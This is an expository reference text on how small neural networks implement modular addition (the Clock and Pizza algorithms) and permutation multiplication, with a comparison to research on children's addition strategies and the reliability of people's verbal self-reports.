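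When p is odd, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still get weak scores. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the main circle in Model A's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three circles.

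### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

With only one circle kept at a time, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores from each of the three main circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

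A fit of 75% is weak support for the Clock, because a pure Pizza would produce a fit about that good. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores from each formula and found that either formula explains 81% of the variance in the other's scores. This is because the Pizza's extra factor averages 2/π (about 0.64) over all pairs and its square averages 1/2, and 0.64² / 0.5 is about 0.81.

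Some of the original evidence for the Clock has a likelihood ratio near 1 relative to the Pizza, because a Pizza network would also have circular embeddings and would also break down if someone removed its few main frequencies. The close fits are more informative. Nanda and colleagues' formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores, while about 81% would be expected from a pure Pizza, so their network's outputs were closer to the Clock's than to the Pizza's.

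Zhong and colleagues also proposed two metrics for classifying networks automatically. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two responses generally differ. The Pizza uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

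Model A's high symmetry value is weaker evidence than it looks. Its constant attention adds the two embeddings with fixed weights before any ReLU, which nearly guarantees symmetry, except for the effect of an extra copy of the second number's embedding that bypasses the attention. The value shows that Model A isn't running the Clock, but one could have predicted this from the design without training the model.

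The second metric, *distance irrelevance*, measures whether the right answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of the scores within each group of pairs that share the same difference, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for nearly all the variation, as in the Pizza, while a value near 1 means that it accounts for hardly any. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

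This metric separates the two models well, but it is undefined for a perfect Clock, which gives every right answer the same score. There is then no variation to divide up, so the ratio is 0/0. In a real Clock-like network, the metric measures the network's imperfections.

To find out when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Mostly constant attention led to the Pizza and mostly ordinary attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came closer to ordinary attention. One very wide network with fully ordinary attention learned a Pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This network is better evidence than Model A that training can produce a Pizza, because nothing in its design prevented multiplication.

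### A common description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem allows a problem modulo 91 to be split into one modulo 7 and one modulo 13, because 7 × 13 = 91. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists among the numbers from 0 to 90. Mathematicians call each list a *coset*.

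A circle can encode the same kind of list. If p = 66 and the frequency is 11, numbers that are 6 apart land on the same point, because 6 × 11 = 66 is a full turn. A neuron that takes its input from this circle responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. If p = 67, those numbers land near each other instead, because 66 is one short of a full turn. McCracken and colleagues call a group of neighbors on such a circle an *approximate coset*.

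On this account, each neuron is active for a group of neighboring numbers that includes the right answer. Which numbers are neighbors depends on the circle's frequency, so adding up the evidence from several circles singles out one answer. This works even when p is a prime like 59, where the exact theorem doesn't help.

They also proved that a network needs few circles. Their formula implies that for p = 59, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than 10% of its own score. For p = 1,000, six frequencies are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

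These networks had one to four layers and many different training settings. In the first layer, a neuron's input before the ReLU was usually close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron in every layer with fitted sums of such waves and keep perfect accuracy. With p = 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. (Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports a similar division of labor in the language model Llama, where some neurons handle sums modulo 2 and others modulo 5.)

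The growth in frequencies and the preference for exact cosets are real tests of the theory. The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is a much weaker test, because the definition allows sets of almost any size and any neuron driven by a single wave is active for a set of neighbors. This is because a wave is positive along part of a circle and negative along the rest.

This account doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, either. McCracken and colleagues allow that Clock and Pizza circuits could be different implementations of the same scheme. They compare the scheme to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

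### The same disc in both models

The same group went further in December 2025, arguing in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) that Models A and B do not differ in the way Zhong and colleagues had claimed.

They downloaded the two original models and looked at neurons in the first layer after attention, before the ReLU. For each model, they plotted the joint state of all the neurons tuned to one frequency, with one point for each pair of inputs. In both models the points formed a filled disc, which is the pattern that midpoints make, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. If attention had already finished adding the angles in Model B, that model's points should have formed the rim of a circle.

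The disc follows from the simple form of the neurons' inputs. Suppose a neuron's input before the ReLU is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ set the positions of the peaks. If the phases are equal, the input can be rewritten as

cos φ × [cos(wa) + cos(wb)] − sin φ × [sin(wa) + sin(wb)]

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Neurons of this form together encode only the midpoint, however many there are. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons keep separate information about a and b, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them.

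They then trained many new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. When the phases are equal, this peak lies on the line a = b. The peaks were close to that line for both constant and ordinary attention, and the two kinds of network had very similar distributions of peaks.

The paper's main text describes this sample as 703 networks drawn from four designs, but two appendices describe 703 networks of each design, or 2,812 in total. The second version is more plausible if the groups were equal, because 703 is not divisible by four. The reported distance between the two attention designs also changes, from 0.024 in the main text to 0.034 in an appendix, on a scale where 0 means identical. Either sample is large enough to show that near-equal phases are common, so the discrepancy matters more for reproducing the work than for the conclusion.

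Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". In support, they prove that the Clock's circle cannot arise before the ReLU under their assumptions. One assumption is that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which already excludes any product of the two waves. The theorem helps distinguish a disc from a torus, but the case against the Clock depends on how well real neurons fit this assumption.

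They mostly fit it well. An appendix reports exceptions in networks with ordinary attention, where some neurons also contain the kind of term that requires multiplication. The authors describe attention there as a weak source of *nonlinearity*, meaning anything beyond weighted sums.

The results for Zhong and colleagues' metrics also fit the conclusion poorly. Neither metric always separates the two attention designs. The designs are fairly close on distance irrelevance, with a distance of 0.21. On gradient symmetricity, their distance is about 0.77, compared with 1.38 for the designs that differ most. The paper's table labels this gradient symmetricity difference very strong, although the text describes the two designs as very close on all metrics.

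### Different stages of the network

Much of the disagreement arises because the research teams measured different parts of the network, and in one case a different network.

| Part of the network | Measured by | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer neurons, before the ReLU | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The same disc in Models A and B |
| Neurons after the ReLU | Nanda and colleagues | Close matches to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), in their own network |
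| Output scores | Zhong and colleagues | Strong dependence on a − b in Model A but not in Model B |
| Effect of the embeddings on the scores | Zhong and colleagues | Nearly symmetric in Model A but not in Model B |

A disc before the ReLU is compatible with a sum of angles after it, because the ReLU can do some of the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues attributed step 2 to attention and the neurons after it together. The reanalysis is good evidence against the stronger claim that attention alone produces the Clock's circle in Model B. It did not examine Nanda and colleagues' network, which had a different modulus and was trained on a much smaller share of the possible pairs.

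Details of that network suggest that it, too, contained something like the disc. It had four *attention heads*, which are separate copies of the attention step that run side by side. Suppose a head gives a the weight ½ + δ and b the weight ½ − δ. If V(a) and V(b) are what it copies from the two numbers, its output is

½[V(a) + V(b)] + δ[V(a) − V(b)]

The first part is the midpoint. The second is a product, because δ also depends on the inputs. In two of the heads, these products mainly involved one frequency each, 35 and 52. In the other two, the values of δ were almost exactly opposite and the copied information was almost the same, so the products nearly canceled, leaving V(a) + V(b). Nanda and colleagues interpreted this pair as amplifying the embeddings, but adding the two embeddings is also the first step of the Pizza algorithm. If this reading is right, the ReLU had to do most of the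 multiplication for the remaining three frequencies.

The disc still doesn't explain why Models A and B differ so much in their gradients and output scores. The small part of the variance outside the disc may matter more than its size suggests. Or the gradient metric may measure responses to embeddings that no actual number has. A small change to an embedding can move it off its circle and change the attention weights, even if the network's states for real inputs all lie on the disc. Any account that treats the two models as the same also has to explain why Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle.

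Two papers from 2026 address this question but don't settle it. In one, Sager and colleagues tested for the Pizza algorithm in networks that had no attention and received the two numbers side by side. They found no sign of it under any of the training methods that produced grokking. In the networks they examined most closely, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit to these networks by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza scores. The Clock formula alone explained only 57% of the variance in their standard networks, but it classified every test pair correctly.

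A network without attention, whose first layer can only add a function of a to a function of b, can therefore produce Clock-like outputs. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that such networks form a torus and depend little on a − b. It also means that a good fit to the Clock formula is not evidence that attention performs the multiplication. Sager and colleagues did not test the disputed networks, which have attention.

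Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, treated the Clock algorithm for modular addition as established and extended it to multiplication. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime p can be relabeled so that multiplying two numbers corresponds to adding their labels. A transformer's embeddings showed no pattern when the numbers were in their usual order, but Nguyen found just four main frequencies after relabeling them. This is strong evidence that the network uses circles based on the new labels. However, the Pizza algorithm could use the same circles, and Nguyen did not report either of Zhong and colleagues' metrics.

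### What counts as the same algorithm

The three groups also use different criteria to identify an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by the pattern of its output scores rather than by its exact circuit because, they say, different circuits can produce the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rely on the shape of the internal representations. McCracken and colleagues use a general scheme that leaves the details open.

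Models A and B can therefore count as running the same algorithm by McCracken and colleagues' definition and different algorithms by Zhong and colleagues'. Both models place numbers on several circles and add up evidence that peaks at the right answer. They differ in whether that evidence weakens when a and b are far apart, which affects where each model makes mistakes when damaged. McCracken and colleagues' coarser description is true of both models, but it can't be used to predict those mistakes.

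A conclusion about algorithms is harder to defend when it rests only on the shape of the representations. An earlier workshop version by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, concluded only that Clock and Pizza circuits are "equivalent representations". The later paper concludes that they implement the same algorithm. This again infers the algorithm from the shape of the representation, with a disc in place of a circle. The Pizza algorithm had already called that kind of inference into question, and it remains weak here because two networks can represent the same midpoint and process it differently afterwards.

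An interchange intervention would test the disputed step more directly. On a 12-hour clock face, a researcher could run the network on 6 + 7, save the state that attention produces, and paste it into a run on 10 + 3. The answer should be 1 with or without the swap, so the researcher would measure its score. If attention has already added the angles, the two states are the same and the score should not change. If attention has produced only a midpoint and the later layers treat it as a Pizza does, the score should rise from 0.26 to 0.97. If the score does not change even though the two states differ, the later layers must be removing the dependence on a − b, and the network would be a Clock in its outputs but not in its attention.

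## Multiplying permutations: two research teams, one network, two algorithms

Two teams trained the same kind of network to multiply permutations and disagreed about both the representation and the algorithm. Researchers also disagree about modular addition, a related task, but they agree that the networks place numbers on circles.

A permutation is a rearrangement. If three cards lie in places 1, 2 and 3, the permutation 231 moves the card in place 1 to place 2, the card in place 2 to place 3 and the card in place 3 to place 1. The product ab is the permutation that has the same effect as a followed by b. The order matters, since 213 followed by 132 is 312, but 132 followed by 213 is 231.

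Both teams studied the 120 permutations of five cards, which mathematicians call S5. There are 14,400 pairs to multiply. The network has no attention. Each of its 128 neurons adds a value that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second, then applies the ReLU. The last layer turns the neurons' activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. As in modular addition, the network first memorizes its training pairs and much later learns to multiply the rest.

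### Matrices and cosets

You can write a permutation as a matrix, a grid with a 1 in row i and column j if the card in place i moves to place j, and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. Mathematicians call any assignment of matrices with this property a *representation* of the permutations. The rest of this reference uses that word differently, so "matrix representation" is clearer here.

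Some matrix representations contain smaller ones. The 3 × 3 grids for three cards contain a set of 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, whose corners stand for the three places. A matrix representation that contains nothing smaller is *irreducible*. S5 has several of these, and two matter most here. The *standard* one consists of 4 × 4 matrices that permute five equidistant points in four-dimensional space, just as the 2 × 2 matrices permute the corners of the triangle. The *sign* assigns each permutation a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

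A *subgroup* is a set of permutations whose products all stay within the set. With three cards, 123 and 213 form a subgroup, because both leave the card in place 3 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a *coset*. For example, following 123 and 213 with 321 gives 321 and 231, the two permutations that move the card in place 3 to place 1. Cosets of this kind sort permutations by where they move one card.

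### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), where ρ is an irreducible matrix representation.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the *trace* of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

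If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab and nothing moves, which gives the largest possible trace. (With rotation matrices, this algorithm is the Clock.)

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces for just the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. The same two representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the embeddings. Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with the standard representation, 7 worked with the sign and 2 were always off. The matrices ρ(ab) could also be recovered almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Removing the part of the activations that encoded the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the parts that encoded only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference.

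This is strong evidence that the network depends on something equivalent to the standard matrix of the product, but much weaker evidence about how the network computes that matrix. Chughtai and colleagues traced the multiplication through individual neurons only for the sign, where it is easy. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, and four neurons can compute the two absolute values. They expected the network to multiply the 4 × 4 matrices similarly, but did not show that it does.

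### A neuron that tests for a coset

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and looked at each neuron's input before the ReLU. The parts that came from a and b each took only a few distinct values. Permutations in the same coset of some subgroup got nearly the same value.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether ab moves the card in place 1 to place 5. Permutation a moves that card to some place k, and b brings a card to place 5 from some place m. The neuron adds these two values:

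| Place (k or m) | Value from a, if a moves card 1 here | Value from b, if b moves the card here to place 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If a moves card 1 to place 2 and b moves the card in place 2 to place 5, the neuron gets 2 − 2 = 0. The values cancel whenever k = m, which is exactly when ab moves card 1 to place 5. If b instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is then active, and the last layer favors answers that don't move card 1 to place 5.

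But if b takes the card from place 1, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2. The ReLU turns this into 0, the same output as when the values cancel. Of the 25 combinations of k and m, 5 give a sum of 0, 10 give a positive sum and 10 give a negative one. Stander and colleagues proposed that neurons with different values, such as the same values with their signs reversed, make up for the lost information. Neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places would together identify the product.

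To find out how common such neurons are, they checked all 156 subgroups of S5, comparing how much each neuron's input varied within a subgroup's cosets with how much it varied overall. In 228 networks trained on five or six cards, the inputs of more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and most hardly varied there at all. In a typical network, this pattern appeared only as the network learned to generalize, so the search does not find it in just any network.

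### Why the first team's evidence fits both accounts

For the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of cards that stay in place, minus one. The trace in step 3 is therefore the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3 − 1 = 2. Stander and colleagues pointed out that a network that counted the cosets shared by ab and c would rank the answers in the same order.

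Researchers still use fits of this kind. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication modulo 165, where some numbers have no inverse. It does so partly because traces explained much of the variance in a transformer's output scores. The S5 case suggests that such a fit does not establish how the network computes the scores.

Recovering the matrices doesn't show that the network multiplied ρ(a) by ρ(b) either, because they can also be recovered from a coset network. If we average the activation of the coset neuron above over all pairs with a given product, we get 0 if the product moves card 1 to place 5 and 2 otherwise. So the part of the activation that depends only on the product carries the same information as one entry in the product's 5 × 5 grid. Twenty-five such neurons give the whole grid, from which we can calculate the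 standard matrix. Removing this information would ruin a coset network too, so the ablation doesn't show that the network multiplied the matrices.

The coset pattern does distinguish between the two algorithms, since the matrix algorithm does not require neurons to take the same value across a coset. Stander and colleagues also could not find the lookup table of matrices, or any matrix multiplication, except for the sign.

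Their interventions were less informative than they had hoped. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so those networks cannot use the coset algorithm. The results went in the same direction anyway:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
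|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the values from a | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues gave particular weight to the absolute-value result because it reduced the loss and the matrix account did not predict it. Wu and colleagues explain it more generally. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in these networks the x/2 terms sum to roughly zero across neurons. Replacing ReLU(x) with |x| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always correct. The same cancellation explains why reversing both signs is harmless.

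Stander and colleagues also removed the neurons that had not settled onto cosets, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. This rules out an important role for those neurons, but it doesn't show how the remaining neurons combine to produce an answer.

### A finite set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons, and that a single structure explains both. The standard matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors. In the trained networks, a neuron's value for a permutation a depends on which of these vectors a moves into a certain position, and on how far that vector extends in one fixed direction. The neuron therefore has only five possible values and is constant on cosets. Its value is also a weighted sum of the entries of a single irreducible matrix, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that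 any function with both properties must have this form.

A function can use a single matrix representation without being constant on the relevant cosets, as the trace does. A function that is constant on cosets can also mix several matrix representations, so cosets alone don't explain why each neuron uses only one.

Neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together. In Wu and colleagues' account, there is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of places i and j, or several that add up to one, and all of them use the same five values, u₁ to u₅. (The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example would do.) If a moves card i to place k, and b brings a card to place j from place m, the neuron computes

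ReLU(uₖ − uₘ)

and the last layer subtracts this from the score of every candidate that moves card i to place j, apart from an amount that is the same for all candidates.

The right answer loses nothing, because k = m for all five cards. For a wrong answer, k and m differ for at least two cards. The five differences uₖ − uₘ add up to zero, because each value is added once and subtracted once. If the five values are all different, at least one difference is therefore positive, and the wrong answer loses points. For example, an answer that swaps places 2 and 4 produces the differences 4 and −4 and loses 4 points. The ReLU turns the −4 into zero, but the 4 from the other neuron is enough to penalize the mistake, so this algorithm doesn't need extra neurons with reversed signs.

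This is closer to Stander and colleagues' algorithm than to Chughtai and colleagues', because the neurons compare places and no step multiplies two matrices. It also explains a result that surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another irreducible representation of the same size, but networks learned it much less often than the standard one. The smallest set of vectors that it permutes has 10 members instead of 5, so a complete circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all irreducible representations of S5, how often networks learned each one correlates with the size of this smallest set, not with the size of the matrices.

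### Compact proofs

Two plausible explanations had already turned out to be incomplete, so Wu and colleagues wanted to test their own more strictly. They used *compact proofs*, a method Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without trying every input.

A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the idealized network's lead, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, and a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on every input where the lead is larger than the limit, so the share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. Because the program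 checks the idealized network against the real weights, a false explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one.

The explanation saves time because the idealized network's lead is the same for every pair of permutations, so the program only has to run that network once. For a fixed number of neurons, the running time of the whole check grows with the square of the number of permutations, rather than with the cube, as it does when trying every pair.

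Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on S5, essentially all of them perfectly accurate. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations. A program based on cosets alone could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, such as exactly which values the neurons use, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

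Of the other 55 networks, about 10 fit the new explanation on inspection, but too loosely for a 95% guarantee. The remaining 45 deviate from it in identifiable ways. In some, the neurons don't all measure the vectors along the same direction. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck on a worse solution. In others, the neurons for some pairs of vectors are missing, and Wu and colleagues can only speculate about what replaces them.

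All 100 networks had both patterns that the earlier teams had relied on, so finding those patterns doesn't show whether a network runs Wu and colleagues' algorithm or one of the unexplained variants. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded from similar patterns that every network they trained, on seven groups, implemented their algorithm. A tight guarantee is much harder to get by accident, because the explanation must account for the weights closely enough to predict the answers.

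### Why training produces these patterns

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training leads to part of this structure. From a random start, each neuron almost surely ends up using a single irreducible matrix representation (and its complex conjugate, if different). The neuron's weights for a, b and the output each correspond to a matrix. All three matrices become *rank one*, meaning that two vectors specify each one, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed the same alignment in their trained networks.

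The proof covers any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying the ReLU, that training uses the complete multiplication table, and that the output scores start small. It therefore doesn't address the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

The theorem better explains the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found than the one that Stander and colleagues found. It implies that a neuron depends on a pair of vectors, but not that these vectors belong to a small set that the matrices permute, which is the property that makes a neuron constant on cosets. It also does not describe how the neurons' vectors are distributed for groups where the order of multiplication matters, such as S5. For these groups, He and colleagues have only experimental evidence that the neurons together give the right answer.

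The two teams also found different matrix representations to be most common. In wide networks trained on permutations of four cards, He and colleagues found that larger matrices were more common, which they attribute to the random starting weights. In 50 networks from Chughtai and colleagues' earlier experiments, the one-dimensional sign representation was among the most common, and the six-dimensional representation, the largest, never appeared. A limited number of neurons could explain the difference, since larger sets of vectors need many more neurons, but nobody has proved this for networks that use the ReLU.

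## Thinking aloud: how children add and what people can report

Networks trained in the same way on the same permutations can end up with different variants of an algorithm. A child can use several algorithms within one session of simple sums, and average reaction times can make them look like a single algorithm.

In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman gave first graders sums such as 5 + 4 and timed how long they took to press the button with the right answer. The researchers compared several ways of counting. If children count out both numbers from zero, the time should rise with the total. If they start at the first number and count up by the second, it should rise with the second number. If they start at the larger number and count up by the smaller, it should depend only on the smaller number. Groen had already studied such models in *Some counting models for first grade performance data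 on simple addition facts*, using times from the third day of testing, when the children knew the task well.

The smaller number predicted the times best, and each increase of 1 in that number added about 400 ms. Groen and Parkman concluded that first graders count up from the larger number, which psychologists call the *min* strategy. For 3 + 6, a child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". Other researchers found the same pattern in Europe and North America, both in groups and in individual children. The min strategy became the standard account for about 15 years.

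### Several strategies behind one straight line

*Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a 1987 experiment in which Siegler timed kindergartners, first graders and second graders as they added, and also recorded how they said they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, their times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. But the children described five strategies, including remembering the answer and counting from one, and reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

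Most children reported at least three strategies, so Siegler had to separate the trials by strategy. Analyzing each person separately revealed the differences between people in Townsend and Fifić's memory experiment, but it would not have separated the strategies that a single child used.

When children said they had used the min strategy, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the full data. It explained less than 40% for every other strategy they reported.

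A made-up example shows how a mixture can produce the straight line. Suppose children remember the answer on 40% of trials, use the min strategy on another 40% and count from one on the remaining 20%. Remembering takes 2 seconds, and the counting strategies take 2 seconds plus 1 second per count.

| Problem | Remember (40%) | Min strategy (40%) | Count from one (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
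| 5 + 1 | 2 s | 3 s | 8 s | 3.6 s |
| 5 + 2 | 2 s | 4 s | 9 s | 4.2 s |
| 5 + 3 | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s | 4.8 s |
| 5 + 4 | 2 s | 6 s | 11 s | 5.4 s |

Children use the min strategy on a minority of trials, and each count takes them a full second. The average times still rise by exactly 0.6 seconds each time the smaller number goes up by 1, so a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that children always use the min strategy and need 0.6 seconds per count.

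Varying the larger number would reveal the mixture, but the effect would be small. Going from 5 + 3 to 6 + 3 adds one count for children who count from one, which raises the average time by 0.2 seconds. That would be easy to miss because real children's times vary a lot.

Children also choose different strategies for different problems. Siegler found that they remember answers most often when both numbers are small. Average times can therefore rise as the numbers get larger, even if no strategy gets slower. If remembering takes 2 seconds and another strategy always takes 6, the average rises from 2.8 to 5.2 seconds as the share of remembered answers falls from 80% to 20%.

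Adults' times rose by only about 20 ms for each increase of one in the smaller number. Nobody counts that fast, so Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer and occasionally count. If adults count as slowly as first graders, who take 400 ms per step, counting on 5% of trials would produce the 20 ms slope. The children's steeper slope could also have come from a mixture of remembering and counting, with counting on more trials.

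Averaging causes a similar problem in studies of practice, where people's times tend to decrease along a smooth curve. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, found that the curve fits improvement within each strategy better than overall improvement on the task, because people also switch to faster strategies.

### How far the children's reports can be trusted

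Siegler's split of the trials could have shown that the reports were wrong. If the children had named strategies at random, the smaller number would have predicted the times about equally well in every group. A child might also have guessed "I counted" after noticing that an answer took a long time. That would put slow trials in the min group, but it wouldn't easily explain why times there followed the smaller number so closely.

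So the reports were informative about the strategies, but individual reports can be wrong. In a follow-up, Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, gave seven problems a day to nine children aged 4 and 5 who had shown no sign of knowing the min strategy. They filmed the children and asked for an explanation after each problem. Over about 30 sessions, seven of the nine discovered the strategy. Some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

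The follow-up also showed that how children add depends partly on which sums they have been doing. When Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums like 2 + 23, which are very tedious to count from one, the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting. The children kept using it after the problems became easier again.

### Wrong explanations

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave a more general reason to distrust such reports. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

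One of their best examples is an experiment by Norman Maier from 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

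In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said that these features had made them dislike the teacher, but the experiment showed that disliking the teacher had made the features more irritating.

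The best evidence about where such explanations come from is an experiment using a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Removing a description of a messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact on readers. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen it predicted much the same effect. Since both groups gave similar answers, the answers probably didn't depend on remembering the experience of reading the description.

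Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, used something close to a negative control. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice, but on some trials the experimenters secretly switched the photographs. Most people didn't notice, and they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. These reasons differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices, so a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence of how the person chose.

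Some of the 1977 results are weaker than they look. In one experiment, students who had memorized the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the intended answer would have given it anyway, and their reasons may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They did not rule out accurate reports, for example from people interrupted in the middle of the process.

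### Reporting thoughts instead of explaining them

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that most of these experiments had asked the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. The most reliable method is to have them think aloud as they work. Putting a mental picture into words takes an extra step but no new reasoning. When asked for reasons, however, people may have to infer something they never attended to.

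This explains many of Nisbett and Wilson's results. A shopper who prefers the stockings on the right has probably never thought "I prefer these because of where they are". People in an experiment also can't remember why they behaved differently from another group, because they never compared themselves with that group. Delayed questions make people's reports even less accurate, because the relevant thoughts have left short-term memory.

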